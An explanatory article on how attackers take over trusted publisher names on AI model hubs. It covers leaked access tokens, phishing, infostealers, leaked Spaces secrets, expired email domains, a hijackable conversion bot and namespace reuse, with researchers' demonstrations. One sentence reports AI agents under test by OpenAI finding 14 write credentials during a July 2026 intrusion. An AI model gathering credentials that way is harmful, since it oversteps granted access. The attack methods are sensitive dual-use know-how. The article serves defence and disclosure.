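# Account takeover on model hubs: stolen publisher credentials and malicious updates under trusted names

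## What does control of a publisher account on a model hub allow?

A model hub is a public website that stores AI models and lets anyone download them by name. Hugging Face is the largest, and ModelScope and OpenCSG work in much the same way. Companies, universities and individuals publish trained models on a hub, and other people use or adapt them, often because they lack the computing power to train their own.

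Each model on a hub is listed under the account that published it. In an account takeover, an attacker steals or resets an account's credentials and gains the ability to publish as that account. The attacker can then change the files published under a name that people and programs already trust. A harmful change of this kind is called a malicious update, and it can reach users who chose the model carefully months earlier and have not looked at it since.

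Model hubs imitate npm and PyPI, the registries from which programmers download JavaScript and Python packages. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2023) found in *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* that a model package has all the parts of an ordinary software package, plus extras such as trained weights and performance figures. Much of what can go wrong with a software package can therefore go wrong with a model too.

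### How a hub stores and serves a model

A model's address has two parts, as in `deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1`. The part before the slash is the namespace, the name of the publisher's account, which here belongs to the Chinese company DeepSeek. The part after the slash names the repository, the versioned folder that holds one model. A repository usually contains the weights (the numbers that training produced), a configuration file describing the network's structure, and a documentation page called the model card. The model card is a text file, `README.md`, which the hub displays as the model's public page (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). Some repositories also contain Python code.

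*A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) describes how Hugging Face gives access to its repositories through Git, the version-control system that programmers use for source code. Git records each change to a repository as a commit and computes a long string, the commit hash, from the commit's contents, so a hash always identifies the same files. A branch is a label that can move from one commit to another. The default branch, `main`, moves to the newest commit whenever someone with permission adds one. A "revision" is a recorded state of the repository, which a user can reach by its hash or through a branch.

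Loading a model takes one line of code. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, give an example that uses `transformers`, Hugging Face's own Python library:

`pipeline("text-generation", model="deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1", trust_remote_code=True)`

The library downloads the files at that address from the hub and assembles the model. The line does not specify a version or check who last changed the files, so the user receives whatever the publisher's account most recently uploaded, unless the user pins the model to an exact commit hash.

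The last argument in the line lets the library run Python files from the repository on the user's own machine. This is useful because newer neural networks often have parts, such as a custom attention mechanism, that only code can express, while older ones used standard layers that a configuration file could describe completely. Without that code, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. But the code runs with the same privileges as any other Python program on the machine, and anyone who can write to the repository can change it.

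### Accounts, roles and tokens

A publisher on a model hub can have a user account, which belongs to one person who logs in with a password, or an organisation account, which lets several users publish under a shared name. An organisation's administrators give each member a role. Some roles allow only reading, others allow changes to repositories, and administrators can also manage the membership. An organisation has no password of its own, so an attacker can publish as a large company by using the credentials of any one member with write permission. That member may be a contractor or someone who has left the project.

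Programs also need credentials. Nobody is there to type a password when a training script uploads its results overnight, so the script's owner creates an access token, a secret string that lets a program act on the hub with some or all of the account's permissions. A read token allows a program to download private files, while a write token allows it to change repositories. The hub can check that a token is valid but cannot identify who is using it.

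An attacker with write permission on a trusted repository can:

- replace the weights with different ones under the same file names;
- edit the configuration, the chat template (a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads) or any Python code in the repository, or add code where there was none;
- rewrite the model card, including its installation instructions;
- delete files, tags, branches or the whole repository, which breaks software that depends on them and may also destroy the record of what changed.

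An attacker with an administrator's login can also add an accomplice as a member or create new tokens, and so keep access after the publisher changes the stolen password. A write token alone does not usually allow this, but it is enough to publish a malicious update.

Edits to the smaller files deserve as much attention as edits to the weights. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign whose operators uploaded two models with a Windows remote-access program hidden at the end of the weight files, in a part that model-loading software never reads. On 26 November 2026 they changed only a short piece of text in each model, the chat template, and from then on the models' replies prompted users to run a command that unpacked the hidden program. The operators had published the models themselves rather than taking over an account,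 but the same steps would work just as well in a stolen repository.

Write permission in one namespace gives the attacker no control over any other. The attacker also cannot alter copies that users have already downloaded or make an old commit hash refer to new files.

### Takeover and three things that resemble it

The word "compromised", which news reports tend to apply to any harmful model under a familiar name, covers at least four different events, and a defence against one may not stop another. These include account takeover, namespace reuse, impersonation and a breach of the hub. In namespace reuse, someone registers a publisher name that its former owner deleted or gave up, so that old references lead to the new owner. Impersonation means publishing under a new name that looks like a trusted one. In a breach of the hub, an intruder gains control of the hub's own systems. The four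 events differ in whether the attacker used the publisher's credentials and whether existing references to the trusted name now lead to the attacker's files.

A stranger who finds a publisher's write token in a public code file can use it to upload new weights under the publisher's name. This is account takeover because the stranger can publish, even without knowing the password or being able to log in to the website. If the token covers a single repository, the takeover is limited to that repository. A read token would expose the publisher's private files but would not allow a takeover.

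If a laboratory closes its account and someone else registers the vacant name, old scripts that load models from that name may fetch the new owner's files. The effect on users can be the same as in a takeover, but the new owner stole nothing and holds a genuine account in the hub's records. No password or token policy at the old laboratory could have prevented this. Prevention depends on the hub's rules about who may register a name and on whether users keep old references.

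HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a lookalike repository that copied the model card of OpenAI's Privacy Filter almost word for word. The main difference was an instruction to run a script, which on Windows downloaded a program that steals passwords and other credentials. The attacker did not take over OpenAI's account, so programs that loaded the genuine model by its correct address were not at risk. Unlike an impersonator, someone who steals an established account does not have to attract new visitors, because the account already has them.

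An intruder in the hub's servers could in principle change files under every publisher's name at once, and publishers could do little about it. When Jiang and colleagues analysed the threats to Hugging Face, they drew one main trust boundary, between what users control and what the company controls internally. Account takeover happens on the users' side of that boundary, and a server breach happens on the company's side. A breach can also lead to a series of takeovers if the intruder copies publishers' tokens from the servers and later uses them to upload models. Ending those takeovers requires revoking the tokens as well as securing the servers.

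Two other situations fall outside all four definitions. In the first, a publisher turns malicious or accepts a harmful change that a stranger proposed. The resulting update is just as dangerous, but the owner still controls the account. In the second, an attacker tampers with a mirror or a stored copy between the hub and the user. The original repository is unchanged, so inspecting it would not reveal the tampering.

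### Why a known name makes users readier to run code

The study by Siddiq and colleagues gives the clearest published description of takeover on a model hub. It covers five hubs and about 45,000 repositories containing custom code. Its threat model includes two kinds of adversary: a developer who deliberately uploads a harmful model, and a "compromised maintainer" whose credentials or tokens someone has hijacked.

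In the study's "Compromised Trusted Account" scenario, the attacker hijacks a trusted maintainer's account and uploads a modified model and malicious code directly to a legitimate, widely used repository. The attacker may put the code in files that run when the model starts up, or tamper with other software the model depends on. Users see the reputation, verified badge or high download count and load the model. Those who have set `trust_remote_code=True` run the attacker's code.

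The study contrasts this with a "Malicious Fork", in which the attacker copies a harmless model, adds the same code and uploads the result to their own repository as an improved version. The two attacks are technically nearly identical, since both depend on the user permitting remote code, but a fork requires more persuasion. The user must first find an unfamiliar repository and then decide to run its code. With a hijacked account, the user is more inclined to give permission because the source looks trustworthy. If the genuine model needs custom code, many users will already have permitted remote code in their scripts.

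This threat model shows what could happen, but not how often it does. Its claim about users' inclinations is plausible, and other evidence is consistent with it. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face practitioners and found that they commonly picked models from leading technology companies such as Google and Meta, citing carefully cleaned datasets and models that are easy to adapt. The sample is small, and these are judgements about quality, not security. The risk is that a user who chose a publisher for its clean data may also trust it to run code, without treating that as a separate decision. Siddiq and colleagues examined more than 600 developer discussions and found persistent confusion about what running remote code implies.

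The other signals of trust also have weaknesses. A verified badge confirms which organisation is behind an account, but not who is logged in or what the files contain. Users can sort search results by likes or downloads, the hub's two measures of popularity. Wu and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the two across 66,909 models (0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings). One reason is that downloads include automated retrievals, while a like is a deliberate act.

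Download counts and likes can be faked. A copy of Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer judged the figures almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the 667 accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. Someone who steals an established account doesn't need to fake these figures, because likes, download counts and badges are attached to the repository or the account and remain there after a malicious commit.

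### How much depends on a few accounts

Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026, almost six times the 555,755 that *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study* counted in March 2024. Hugging Face has more than 18 million users, including more than 200,000 companies, according to Huang's *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). It still belonged to its existing shareholders on 4 December 2026, because the purchase Nvidia announced in September was awaiting regulatory clearance, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

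The total number of models is a poor measure of exposure, because hardly anyone uses most of them. The most detailed count is in *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025), a community article based on data from 1 October 2025. An "entity" is a publisher that may run several accounts; Google has four. The top 50 entities owned 72,423 of the 2,126,833 models then on the hub, or 3.41%, and received 80.22% of about 45.4 billion downloads. The 1,000 most downloaded models received 77.89% of downloads. According to the article, the hub displays some download numbers wrongly, so these figures are better read as orders of magnitude than as exact shares.

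Later figures agree that downloads are concentrated in a small share of models. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open-source AI, attributed 49.6% of all downloads to the 200 most popular models, about 0.01% of all models. theCUBE Research, an analyst firm, attributes 99.2% of downloads to 1.5% of repositories. Their figures for little-used models are harder to reconcile. Hugging Face found that about half of all models had fewer than 200 downloads, while theCUBE Research put the share at 85.6%. This difference hardly matters for takeover risk, because an attacker who wants to reach many users would ignore those models.

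As Düzgün points out, a model's download count can exceed the number of people downloading it. One company's servers may fetch the same model thousands of times. Such automated downloads inflate estimates of the number of potential victims, but they also indicate that software is fetching the files with nobody watching.

Not all of the most downloaded publishers are large companies with security departments. The most downloaded account in the 2025 count was `sentence-transformers`, which came out of a university laboratory in Darmstadt. Sixteen of the 50 entities were individuals, who together received 12.1% of the group's downloads, or roughly 4.4 billion. Only six of the sixteen had published a new model in 2025. The most popular of the sixteen had barely 300 followers and had released nothing new for three years. Download figures don't show whether owners who no longer publish still look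 after their accounts, and some may. But those who have moved on to other work are less likely to notice an unfamiliar login or an unexpected commit, even though other people's software still downloads their models.

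## How do attackers get a publisher's credentials?

An attacker can publish under a publisher's name on a model hub after obtaining the publisher's password, a browser session that is already logged in, or an access token that gives a program write access. An attacker can also take over the account's email address and ask the hub to reset the password.

Many websites, including Hugging Face, offer two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code from a phone. A program with an access token skips this step because it doesn't log in.

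### Tokens left in public code

Developers often test a script by pasting a token into it. If they later publish the script, anyone can read the token. Deleting the line afterwards does not remove the token, because Git keeps the earlier version of the file. Wiz's *Exposure Report* describes a Hugging Face token in a deleted fork (a copy of someone else's code repository) that gave access to about 1,000 private models belonging to a leading AI company. A token with only read permission would have been enough for that, so the case shows that private models were exposed, but not necessarily that an attacker could have taken over the account.

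The security company GitGuardian detected 23,770,171 secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024, 25% more than the year before, according to a count cited in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026). The count covers passwords and keys for every kind of service. Kenney and colleagues warn that the total depends on how the detector defines a secret, and that a detected secret may no longer work.

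In November 2023, researchers at the security company Lasso searched for Hugging Face tokens and checked whether each one worked (Lanyado, 2023, *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed*). The tokens begin with one of a few known prefixes, so they are easy to search for, but GitHub displayed only the first 100 results of a query that had about 2,400 matches. The researchers repeated the query with different opening letters until each version had few enough matches to read in full. Hugging Face's search engine handled partial strings erratically, so they had to adjust their method before it returned everything.

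Some of the apparent tokens might have expired, so the researchers submitted each one to `whoami`, a Hugging Face function that identifies the account a token belongs to. For a valid token, it returned the owner's name, email address and organisations, and the permissions of both the owner and the token. The researchers later used the email addresses to warn the owners.

The researchers found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave them access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Google and VMware. Lanyado reports that 655 users' tokens had write permissions, 77 of them to organisations. So about 39% of the valid tokens allowed changes to something on the hub, but fewer than 5% allowed changes to an organisation's repositories. The 723 organisations include those to which the researchers had only read access.

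Some press accounts have mixed these numbers up. TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* reports that tokens from 655 organisations had write permission, but Lasso's figure was 77. SecurityWeek quotes the figures correctly.

The researchers had full read and write access to the organisations behind Meta's Llama 2, BigScience Workshop's BLOOM and EleutherAI's Pythia, three well-known families of open language models. They demonstrated this by creating a new model repository called `test` under the name `meta-llama`. Lanyado does not describe them changing an existing model, but the same permission would have let them do so. The tokens also gave write access to 14 datasets with tens or hundreds of thousands of downloads a month, and read access to more than ten thousand private models.

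The researchers also found that organisation tokens, an older type that belonged to an organisation rather than to one member, still gave read access. Hugging Face had announced their retirement and blocked them in its Python library. The tokens no longer gave write access, but the library's block was the only barrier to reading. After a small edit to the library's login function, the researchers used one of these tokens to download a private Microsoft model.

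Lasso informed the owners and Hugging Face. Meta, Google, Microsoft, VMware and many others revoked their tokens and removed the code that contained them on the same day. Hugging Face stopped organisation tokens from reading private files. Lanyado also recommended that Hugging Face constantly scan for exposed tokens and either revoke them or notify their owners, as GitHub did with its own. Six months later, Hugging Face announced in its *Space secrets leak disclosure* (2024) that it had removed organisation tokens completely and expanded its system for finding and revoking leaked tokens.

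Lasso's search showed that outsiders could have published as Meta or EleutherAI, but it could not show whether anyone else had found the tokens first. Exposed tokens could still be found after Hugging Face improved its detection. During the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found 14 user credentials with write access in a public dataset on the hub.

### Phishing and password-stealing malware

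A phishing page imitates a login page and collects the password the victim types. More elaborate pages pass the victim's input, including the one-time code, to the real site as it arrives and keep the logged-in session the site returns. The attacker can then do whatever the publisher could do in a browser, such as creating a token that works after the session ends.

Attackers host phishing pages on model hubs. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Hackers used Hugging Face's AI site builder to create fake Microsoft login* that the security company Aikido found 42 phishing pages on Hugging Face Spaces, which runs small web apps for the hub's users. The attackers had built 29 of them with DeepSite, an AI app on the hub that generates websites. The pages imitated Microsoft, PayPal and 26 other brands. This is evidence that criminals find the hub convenient for hosting such pages, but we can infer little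 from it about how often anyone phishes model publishers. However, a page at a Hugging Face address would look more natural to a model publisher than to a PayPal customer.

An attacker can also trick a publisher into granting access without asking for a password. Hugging Face uses a standard called OAuth to let apps ask logged-in users for permission to act on their behalf. If the user agrees, the app receives a token with the permissions it asked for. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied this arrangement across 972,546 apps on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official app for training models, asks for write access so that it can save the finished model to the user's account.

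AutoTrain has a good reason to request the user's token, but a malicious training app could make the same request and give the same reason. Publishers who train models this way are used to granting such requests. Replicate's design is safer in this respect because it creates the new model itself and does not pass the user's token to the training app.

Password-stealing malware, often called an infostealer, copies credentials from the victim's computer. It typically takes the passwords saved in the browser and the cookies that keep the browser logged in. The thief can use the cookies to continue an existing session without a password or code. A developer's computer usually also holds access tokens. For example, Hugging Face's command-line login saves the token in a file in the user's home folder so that later scripts can find it.

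Two campaigns in 2026 spread infostealers through Hugging Face. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reports that attackers used 3,501 Spaces and 1,559 GitHub repositories to advertise fake video game cheats, and that one installer carried an infostealer for Windows. Few people looking for game cheats publish popular models. The other campaign used a lookalike of OpenAI's Privacy Filter to install a credential stealer. It is more worrying for publishers because it attracted people who download models and run scripts from the hub, and they are much more likely to have a Hugging Face token on their computers.

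Malicious npm and PyPI packages steal developers' credentials in much the same way, so a publisher can lose a hub token without ever downloading a bad model. Neither of the Hugging Face campaigns is known to have led to the takeover of a publisher's account. Stolen credentials are often passed to someone else before they are used, so it is hard to trace a takeover to the malware that stole them.

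### Secrets in hosted apps and build systems

A Space often needs credentials, such as a Hugging Face token to load a private model or a key for another company's service. Hugging Face advises entering these as "secrets" in the Space's settings instead of writing them into the code. When the Space starts, Hugging Face passes the secrets to it as environment variables, named values the running program can read. This keeps them out of the public source code, but anyone who can make the app run a command or reveal its files may still be able to read them.

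Security Boulevard's *Exploiting File Read Vulnerabilities in Gradio to Steal Secrets from Hugging Face* (2024) describes two flaws in Gradio, a popular toolkit for building apps' web pages. The flaws, CVE-2023-51449 and CVE-2024-1561, let an outsider read any file on a server running a vulnerable version. On a Hugging Face Space, this included the system file that lists the app's environment variables, which contain its secrets. The researchers who discovered the flaws reported them to Hugging Face in December 2023.

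Fixing a toolkit does not fix the apps built with older versions. Gu and colleagues found 139,475 apps, about one in seven, running outdated toolkits with known flaws that let an attacker run code. Another 1,442 apps appeared to pass visitors' input into commands unsafely because of mistakes in their own code. These counts come from an automated scan, and many of the apps probably hold no token worth stealing.

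The study also examined apps' activity logs. Hugging Face showed the button for viewing an app's log only to its developer, but any user could retrieve the log of any public app. Gu and colleagues identified 936 apps whose logs might have exposed secrets even though the developers had followed the official advice on handling them. They checked a sample manually and confirmed many of the leaks.

This leak poses less risk of account takeover on Hugging Face than you might expect from the number, because the platform masks its own tokens in the logs but leaves other companies' keys readable. An attacker who reads the logs is more likely to find an OpenAI key or a database password than a token for publishing models. A Hugging Face token can still leak through an app's source code or its container image, the packaged copy of the app and its software that many developers leave open to download.

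An attacker who puts a backdoor in an app may be able to collect a token from everyone who duplicates it. Spaces have a duplicate button, and users normally add their own secrets to the copy, where the backdoor runs alongside them. Gu and colleagues found 27 apps containing backdoors, some of which had been online for more than a year and had spread through duplication.

The best-documented suspected theft of hosted secrets involved the platform itself. On 31 May 2024 Hugging Face announced that it had detected unauthorised access to Spaces earlier that week and suspected that an outsider could have read some of the users' secrets. The company revoked a number of Hugging Face tokens among those secrets and emailed their owners. It also advised users to replace all other keys, hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement and data protection authorities.

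Hugging Face did not say how many secrets were at risk or how the intruder got in. As Kenney and colleagues point out, the announcement does not establish that anyone copied all the secrets or misused any of them. If the intruder obtained write tokens, they could have used them to take over the owners' accounts until Hugging Face revoked them.

Hugging Face added a key management service for Spaces secrets and made fine-grained tokens the default. Users can restrict these tokens to particular repositories and actions. The company also planned to retire the older "classic" tokens, which give read or write access to everything the owner can reach. A key management service makes stored secrets harder to steal, but the running app still needs to read them. Apps still received their secrets as environment variables when Gu and colleagues studied Spaces, using data from September 2024 to December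 2025. After the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) again recommended that users replace their tokens.

Publishers who release models automatically often keep a write token in a build system, a service that tests and packages software whenever its code changes. The clearest evidence of this risk comes from outside model hubs. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 incident at the build service Travis CI, where 4.7 million publicly readable logs contained more than 73,000 credentials. Anyone could have copied a model hub token if it had appeared in one of those logs.

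### Recovery through an expired email domain

Hubs, like most websites, let users reset a forgotten password through a link sent by email, so an attacker who controls the email account doesn't need the password. People who use an address at their own domain, such as `name@example.com`, are vulnerable because domain registrations expire unless the owner keeps paying. After a domain lapses, anyone can register it and receive all mail sent to its old addresses.

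In November 2026 a group of researchers demonstrated the problem on the account behind Kokoro-82M, a text-to-speech model. Antipov (2026), in *Google, NVIDIA и Intel используют инструменты с Kokoro*, summarises the report that one of them, Alon Hertz, published on 17 November. Users had downloaded Kokoro more than 180 million times and were downloading it nearly 13 million times a month. Its author, who goes by Hexgrad, had last updated it in April 2025, and the project's activity on GitHub and PyPI stopped at about the same time. Hexgrad's Hugging Face profile lists no organisations, so the model is held in one person's account.

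The researchers noticed the domain `hexgrad.com` in a public file, `DONATE.md`. The previous owner had let the domain lapse, so the researchers registered it, asked Hugging Face for a password reset and gained access to the account. They did not need to find a flaw in the hub's software or deceive anyone, and Hugging Face's systems did not flag the change of control as suspicious.

They could then have replaced the model, but they did not upload any altered files to the Kokoro repository. On their own equipment, they used an ordinary gaming graphics card to change the model's weights in 87 seconds so that the speech no longer matched the written text. They left the application, configuration, voice file and code unchanged. A separate experiment with a different account indicated that Hugging Face might not detect such a change.

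Developers at Google, NVIDIA and Intel support Kokoro in their tools, and AMD and Amazon Web Services have published instructions for integrating it. A malicious update might not have reached all five companies' customers, because some of the tools may pin an exact commit.

Hertz reported the problem to Hugging Face, which had not responded publicly when he published his write-up. Antipov found no sign that anyone had distributed an altered Kokoro. The demonstration is still stronger evidence than a theoretical warning, because the researchers took over a real account with a very large number of downloads.

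Nobody has published a count of hub accounts that depend on expired domains. Their owners are likely to include individuals who have stopped working on a popular model, although many of these people may use a large email provider, which avoids the problem. A company that closes down can put more accounts at risk, because whoever registers its expired domain receives mail sent to every former employee and may be able to reset the passwords of several accounts.

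### Automated accounts with write access

Some accounts on a hub belong to programs. One of the busiest is SFconvertbot. Hugging Face created it to convert models from pickle, a file format that can run code when opened, to safetensors, which holds only numbers. A user enters the name of a public repository in a web app, which converts the weights. The bot then opens a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only if the repository's owner accepts it. Anyone can request a conversion, even for someone else's repository.

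HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains how an attacker could have taken over the conversion bot. The app had to open a pickle file to convert it, and opening the file ran any code it contained. The bot's access token was in an environment variable in the same container, so code in a malicious model submitted for conversion could read the token and send it to the attacker.

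HiddenLayer's researchers tried the method on a local copy of the service, then submitted a prepared model to the real one. Their code ran and the bot opened a pull request. They also confirmed with a harmless test that code inside the app could contact an outside server, but they did not extract the token.

They also tested whether an attacker could stay inside the service and alter each model that later users converted. In a Space they built to resemble the original, a change made by one visitor was still active after a page refresh. Gu and colleagues later found that apps on all three hubs they studied could handle different users' requests in the same container without proper separation. In the conversion service, this would have exposed users who supplied their own token to convert a private repository. An attacker who stole such a token could have published directly as that user.

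The bot's own token was more limited. An attacker could use it to propose changes to any repository under the bot's trusted name, but not to make them. The attack depended on owners accepting the proposals, and there is good evidence that they would have. When HiddenLayer wrote its report, the bot had made 42,657 contributions, and both Google and Microsoft had accepted some of them. On one Google model with more than 3.8 million monthly downloads, the only pull request Google had accepted came from the bot. Owners also had no easy way to check the bot's work, since a change to a model's weights involves millions of numbers, which nobody can review by eye.

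This attack exploited a weakness in the service that opened the older pickle files. The news summary *Some Models Pose Security Risk* calls it a way to compromise safetensors, but the researchers did not break that format, and opening a safetensors file still runs no code.

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing so it could shut down the service or add protection. It is not clear from public statements what Hugging Face changed in the bot, and the company's May 2024 announcement covers the storage of secrets in Spaces but not the conversion service. The service opened files with PyTorch, whose loading function has refused by default to run arbitrary code from pickle files since version 2.6, released in January 2025. That should block HiddenLayer's original method on an up-to-date service that keeps the default. However, a bot that holds a powerful token while processing strangers'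 files would still be at risk from any new flaw in the software that opens them.

### Which routes does two-factor login block?

Two-factor login works well against an attacker who has only a password. It gives little or no protection once the attacker has a token or session, because the hub has already accepted the login that created it.

| Route | What the attacker obtains | Does two-factor login stop it? |
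|---|---|---|
| Token in public code | A working token | No |
| Phishing page | A password, and sometimes a code or session | Yes for a password alone; a page that relays the code can defeat it |
| Deceptive app permission | A token that the user approved | No |
| Infostealer | Saved passwords, session cookies and tokens | Only for the passwords |
| Hosted app or build system | Tokens stored as secrets | No |
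| Expired email domain | A password reset | Yes, if the hub still asks for the second factor after the reset |
| Hijacked bot | The bot's token, or tokens that its users supply | No |

Some second factors resist phishing better than others. A victim can type a six-digit code into a fake page, and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. A hardware security key or a passkey responds only to the real web address, so the attacker gets nothing usable from a fake page. Neither helps if the publisher approves a malicious app while logged in to the real site.

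Whether an attacker who acquires an expired domain can take over the account depends on the hub's recovery rules. Two-factor login won't stop them if the hub will also remove the second factor after only an email confirmation. In the Kokoro demonstration a password reset was enough to get in, so Hexgrad's account probably had no second factor. Turning one on would have been an easy defence for an owner who later stopped visiting the site.

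Most of the evidence from model hubs concerns tokens. Lasso's researchers found working tokens, the 2024 intruder may have read tokens among the Spaces secrets, and HiddenLayer's method would have exposed the bot's token. Even if Meta, BigScience and EleutherAI had required two-factor login from every member in November 2023, anyone with the tokens Lasso found could still have published under their names.

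## Can an attacker take over a trusted name without stealing credentials?

Yes, an attacker can do this through namespace reuse if the publisher has given up the name. When a publisher deletes or renames its Hugging Face account, anyone can usually register the old name.

### How a vacant name changes hands

*Model Namespace Reuse*, by Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Palo Alto Networks' security research group Unit 42, describes two forms of the problem. The paper's example is an invented company, DentalAI, whose model `DentalAI/toothfAIry` finds cavities in dental images.

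In the first form, DentalAI deletes its account, which also removes the model. Programs that request the model get a "not found" error. An attacker then registers the name `DentalAI`, creates a repository called `toothfAIry` and uploads harmful files. The address works again, and any program that still uses it downloads the attacker's files.

The error gives users some warning. If a product stops working because a model is missing, a developer will usually switch to another model and remove the old address from the code. The remaining references are more likely to be in code or text that people rarely run or read. Saraf and Balassiano found reusable names in model cards, documentation, default settings and example notebooks.

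The second form involves a change of owner and gives no such warning:

1. Another company, Dentalligence, buys DentalAI and moves the model to its own account. The new address is `Dentalligence/toothfAIry`.
2. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old address to the new one, both on the website and for programs, so existing code continues to work.
3. DentalAI's administrators delete the old account, which is now empty. The redirect still works.
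4. An attacker registers `DentalAI` and creates a repository called `toothfAIry`. The new repository takes priority over the redirect, so the old address now leads to the attacker's files.

Users never see an interruption. Developers who kept using the old address because it still worked receive the attacker's model the next time they download from it. Dentalligence is unlikely to notice either, because the genuine model is intact at its new address.

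According to Hugging Face's *Repository Settings*, a person moving a repository between two organisations must be an administrator of the first and have write permission in the second. But the page does not cover what happens to the old publisher's name. In the example, DentalAI could have prevented the attack by keeping its empty account.

### AI-Jacking and the cloud catalogues

The company Legit Security had already described the redirect problem in 2023 and called the attack "AIJacking", after "RepoJacking", a similar attack on GitHub. Security Boulevard carried the report that October in *Legit Discovers AI Jacking Vulnerability in Popular Hugging Face AI Platform* (2023).

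Legit Security's *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted* describes how the researchers first tried the attack on their own account. They renamed `high-rep-account` to `new-high-rep-account`, and Hugging Face redirected requests to the new name. The old name was then available to register, so a publisher can lose control of a name by changing it, without deleting anything.

Hugging Face had no public archive of former names, so the researchers used the Wayback Machine, which stores old copies of web pages. They collected model names from copies made on several dates, requested each model and noted which requests Hugging Face redirected. They found tens of vulnerable accounts this way and suspected there were many more, because the Wayback Machine had not saved every page.

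One of the vacant names was `sberbank-ai`, the former name of `ai-forever`, a publisher whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total. Legit Security took over the old name and reported the problem. Hugging Face replied that its existing internal mechanism for retiring popular names had missed this one. The company then added `sberbank-ai` to its blocklist by hand.

The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking* reports that an attacker could have corrupted hundreds of thousands of developers' apps that relied on these models. However, Legit Security's report gives a number of downloads, not apps, and one app can download a model many times. The Information's article also quotes Liav Caspi, a co-founder of Legit Security, who is concerned that if Hugging Face automatically retired only the most popular names, its staff would have to deal with all the others manually.

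Saraf and Balassiano later showed that vacant names could also affect people who never visited Hugging Face. They examined Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for building and running AI models. Customers can deploy many Hugging Face models from its catalogue, Model Garden, in a few steps. A green tick marks the models Google has verified will run on the service.

The researchers searched the catalogue for models whose publishers no longer had a Hugging Face account and found several that Google still listed as verified. They registered one of the vacant names and recreated the model at its old address, adding code that would connect to their server and let them enter commands. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code ran and gave them access to the container that hosted it. The container had only limited scope within Google's cloud.

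The same method worked on Azure AI Foundry, Microsoft's equivalent service, with another vacant name. The researchers gained the permissions of the endpoint, the service through which a customer runs the deployed model. An attacker could use these permissions to gain initial access to the customer's Azure environment, and the damage would depend on what the customer had allowed the endpoint to do. The researchers removed the harmful code from both models after the tests.

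Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models, whose publishers no longer exist, and blocks their deployment. This should catch a name that is vacant when the scan runs. But if an attacker registers the name between scans, the publisher will appear to exist again, and Google would have to detect the change of owner. Saraf and Balassiano do not say whether the scan checks for this, and they describe no comparable change at Microsoft.

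They also searched GitHub for open-source projects that load models from Hugging Face, extracted the model names and checked whether each publisher's name was available. Thousands of projects, some of them well known, contained at least one name that an attacker could reclaim. These projects were exposed, but some of the references may be in code that hardly anyone runs. Other references still worked through redirects, so users had no reason to suspect a problem.

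Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, offered thousands of models from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found several there with reusable names too, but they don't describe a test attack on Kaggle. Kaggle users could have received an attacker's model from a catalogue they trusted without knowing the model came from Hugging Face.

### Reused names in hosted apps

The study of hosted apps by Gu and colleagues found two further problems with names on Hugging Face. Both concern Spaces.

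In the first, called a "Ghost Token Attack", the attacker holds the name before the victim does. Suppose a company is active on GitHub but has not yet joined Hugging Face. The attacker registers the company's name on Hugging Face, creates a private app with the name the company is likely to choose for its own app, and obtains a temporary access token for it. The attacker then deletes the app and the account. If the company later registers the name and creates an app at the same address, the attacker's token opens the company's app, even if it is private.

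This worked because Hugging Face did not cancel the tokens when the app's owner changed. Each token identified an app by its address and remained valid for 24 hours. An attacker who didn't know when the company would join could keep creating and deleting the account to get fresh tokens.

The attacker also has to guess both parts of the address. Gu and colleagues compared names on the two sites to see how hard this would be. Of 8,462 organisations with apps on Hugging Face, 4,329 had the same name as a GitHub organisation. Those organisations had 10,548 apps, but only 515 shared a name with one of the organisation's GitHub repositories. So the organisation's name is often easy to guess, but the app's name usually isn't. One exception is Mozilla's `mozilla-ai` account, where seven of ten apps had matching names.

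Gu and colleagues consider the attack feasible in practice. It seems most likely to succeed against a company whose plans the attacker can anticipate, since the company must create the app within a day of the attacker's last token. A successful attacker would gain access to one app, not to the company's models. But if the company had turned on Dev Mode, which lets developers edit a running app, the attacker could use the same kind of token to change the app's code and read its secrets, which could include a write token for the company's account.

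The second problem is that apps from different publishers can have names that produce the same web address. Hugging Face forms each app's address by joining the publisher's name and the app's name with a hyphen. Both names can also contain hyphens, so `user/space-name` and `user-space/name` both produce `user-space-name.hf.space`. If both apps exist, Hugging Face adds random characters to the newer one's address. But if the owner of the first app has deleted it, the second app gets the original address.

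Other websites can embed an app. If its owner deletes the app, an attacker can create another one that receives the same address, and those websites will show the attacker's content. The attacker does not need the deleted app's publisher name, so this can happen even if the publisher still has an account.

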